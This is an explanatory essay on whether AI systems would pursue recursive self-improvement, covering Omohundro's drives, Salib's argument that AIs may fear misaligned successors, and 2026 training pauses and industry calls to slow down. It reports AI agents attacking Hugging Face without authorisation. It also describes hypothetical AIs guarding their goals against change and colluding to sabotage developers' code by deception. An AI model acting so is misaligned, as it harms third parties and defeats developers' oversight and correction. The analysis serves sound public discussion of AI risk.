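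Chalmers includes the phrase "absent defeaters" to allow for cases where a capacity to self-improve goes unused. In his usage, someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. Defeaters can therefore be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money, or motivational. A motivational defeater arises when people or machines do not want to take the next step, or when someone else stops them by legal, financial or military means.

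Chalmers considers defeaters a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Machines more intelligent than people might decline to create successors because their designers made them that way, or because they realise that successors are not in their interests.

A small reluctance at each step could add up over a long series. If each of the 49 generations in the earlier example has an independent 2 per cent chance of stopping the series, the chance of completing it is 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37 per cent. A believer in the explosion can reply that one machine with a strong desire to create greater machines would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first. If other machines of similar ability already exist, they may be able to control it.

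### Growth instead of replacement

Good's answer is adequate for a machine that cares only about its job or its survival, but it is less convincing for one that cares about a result. For example, someone devoted to protecting a forest might refuse a drug that doubled their intelligence but could make them indifferent to trees, because the forest might be lost even though they would survive.

Good wrote in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or many. Whether a machine that rebuilds itself in stages remains the same machine could also be a matter of definition. But whether it still pursues its original aims is a question of fact, which Good did not discuss.

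### Why almost any goal might be enough

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to improve itself. A system that looks ahead will choose the actions it expects to serve its goals best. Improvements to its software or hardware last, so they help with everything it does later. Omohundro concludes that such systems will be highly motivated to study themselves and find improvements. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The system would avoid changes that made it worse at meeting its goals.

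The argument is strongest for goals that take a long time to achieve. Suppose a machine has 1,000 days to make as many paper clips as it can, and could become 5 per cent faster by spending ten of those days redesigning itself. In the remaining 990 days it would make as many paper clips as it would have made in 1,039.5 days at its old speed. With fewer than 210 days left, the same redesign would reduce the total number of paper clips. A machine whose only task is to translate one letter has no reason to redesign itself.

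Diminishing returns also weaken the motive to self-improve. If each later redesign takes ten days but brings half the gain of the last, the machine should stop after three. A fourth would make it only 0.6 per cent faster, and the machine would need more than 1,600 days remaining to recover the ten days spent on it. The machine could still improve itself, but doing so would not serve its goal. Omohundro's drive is therefore strongest when goals are open-ended and gains are large, and an explosion needs large gains anyway.

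*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a more cautious version of the argument, that AI systems that can improve themselves "probably will" because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. It adds that the changes they make might not be ones people would like.

### The idle genius

In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski used his brilliant but idle roommate to argue against the assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. He said an AI might do very little except persuade people to bring it brownies. He also doubted that a complex mind would have one simple goal, and suggested that a machine built to maximise paper clips might spend its time writing poems about them.

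The roommate is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence alone produces ambition. He is a weaker counterexample to Omohundro's argument, which is about systems that reliably choose whatever serves their goals. The roommate also had no easy way to make himself cleverer. If ten days of effort could have made him permanently better at *World of Warcraft*, he might well have put in the effort.

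In MIT Technology Review, a writer who describes himself as a brain engineer argued that predictions of a feedback loop leave out how a machine's motivation might change as its intelligence grows. A machine could begin with a strong drive to improve and then lose it. Omohundro would expect a machine to guard against this, because losing its present goals would make it less likely to achieve them. But to do so, the machine would have to know which changes would alter its goals.

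### An AI with reason to fear its successor

People worry that they can't ensure that a more capable AI will share their goals. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same problem. If it can't solve the problem, it has reason not to build the more capable AI.

Copying an AI's goal into its successor may not help the first AI achieve it. Suppose the first AI's instructions reward it only for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with the same instructions is rewarded only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel, and the successor is better at competing.

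The first AI could instead use exactly the same reward for itself and its successor. But training may have given the first AI a goal that differs from the one its makers rewarded. If they rewarded it for making paper clips, it might have learned to value bending metal, which usually produced them. Its successor might find that casting paper clips is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would then be a failure by the first AI's standard, even though its makers would consider it an improvement.

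Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of mismatch. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual world where it collected keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so every key was useful. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

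The same risk applies when an AI changes itself, which is the case Good relied on. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, added that an AI that had acquired new goals would want to protect them, and so would not want to change back.

Salib makes a partial exception for better hardware, which is close to Good's "new equipment". He calls it a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement because the program stays the same. But a mind that ran far faster might develop different priorities. The AI might also have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. Good's answer is therefore most convincing for the slowest kind of improvement, and it gives little support to a hard take-off.

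Salib predicts that if AI systems get to decide, progress will level off for a time at roughly human level. He argues that understanding the danger of self-improvement is easier than improving AI, which is in turn easier than controlling the improved system's goals. A system able to improve itself would therefore already understand the danger well enough to hesitate.

How long an AI hesitated to improve itself would depend on what it stood to lose. Suppose that it can achieve 10 units of its goal as it is, and that an improved version would achieve 100 if it shared the goal and nothing if it didn't. Improvement is worth the risk if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 per cent. If a successor with other goals would do 50 units of damage, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. But Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expected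 to achieve only 1 unit before being switched off would have less to lose, and if there were no risk of damage, a chance of just over 1 per cent would be enough.

Salib gives a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to improve itself. He does not show that none would, and systems that care little about preserving their goals would have no reason to hold back.

### People can supply the motive

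An AI system's reluctance to improve itself matters much less if people decide whether to improve it. Salib limits his argument to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and leaves out tools that people use to improve AI. He also warns that people could push AI beyond the human level themselves. Money, prestige and rivalry motivate companies to do so, and companies already use AI systems to help build the next models. If most models refused to help, a company could use one that agreed.

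A machine's reluctance to improve itself would stop the process only if the machine successfully resisted its developers. Salib suggests that AI systems might agree among themselves to hold up human research, for example by adding faults to the researchers' code. The systems would have to be capable enough to deceive their developers and also afraid of anything more capable. Developers who noticed could retrain them, and whether an explosion went ahead would then depend mainly on what the developers and their governments wanted.

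### The pauses of 2026

Developers have shown that they can interrupt training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI (2026) said in *Path to Astra* that it then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

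In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*

These decisions are evidence that companies can interrupt their work despite commercial pressure. But the August pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. They were also prompted by incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop when its research was going well. Anthropic's overall progress remained fast, by METR's estimate.

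The pauses also came while people still had time to react. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A week's delay could take up all the time available in a take-off that lasts days, though it would hardly matter in one that lasts decades.

### Calls to slow down

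Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more lasting restraint in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build the next generation. He said companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In 2023 he had thought calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

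Amodei wanted independent evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on the pace of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators. The limits would need government support, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

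Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, backed Amodei too, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse but need not interrupt recursive self-improvement, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, as Anthropic's staff already do.

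The companies also had strong reasons to continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India reported in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that xAI had raised 20 billion dollars to speed up its own development. These incentives make voluntary restraint less dependable, though they don't prove that Amodei was insincere.

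Governments were less receptive than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Chalmers had heard the same reasoning years earlier at West Point, the American military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether the government might try to prevent the development of machines more intelligent than people. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power would build them first.

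A shared slowdown can easily fail even among developers who mostly want it. If five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. That chance rises if they can check on each other, because a developer that knows its rivals are waiting has less reason to hurry. This is the main argument for Amodei's evaluators.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to raise its safety standards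 also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence.

A speed limit could prevent a hard take-off without preventing an explosion. If the law required three months of checks on every generation of machines, 49 generations would take more than twelve years. People would have time to respond and could tighten the limit if the checks found problems. But the limit would have to cover models that companies use only internally, and it would not bind developers in countries that refused to adopt it.
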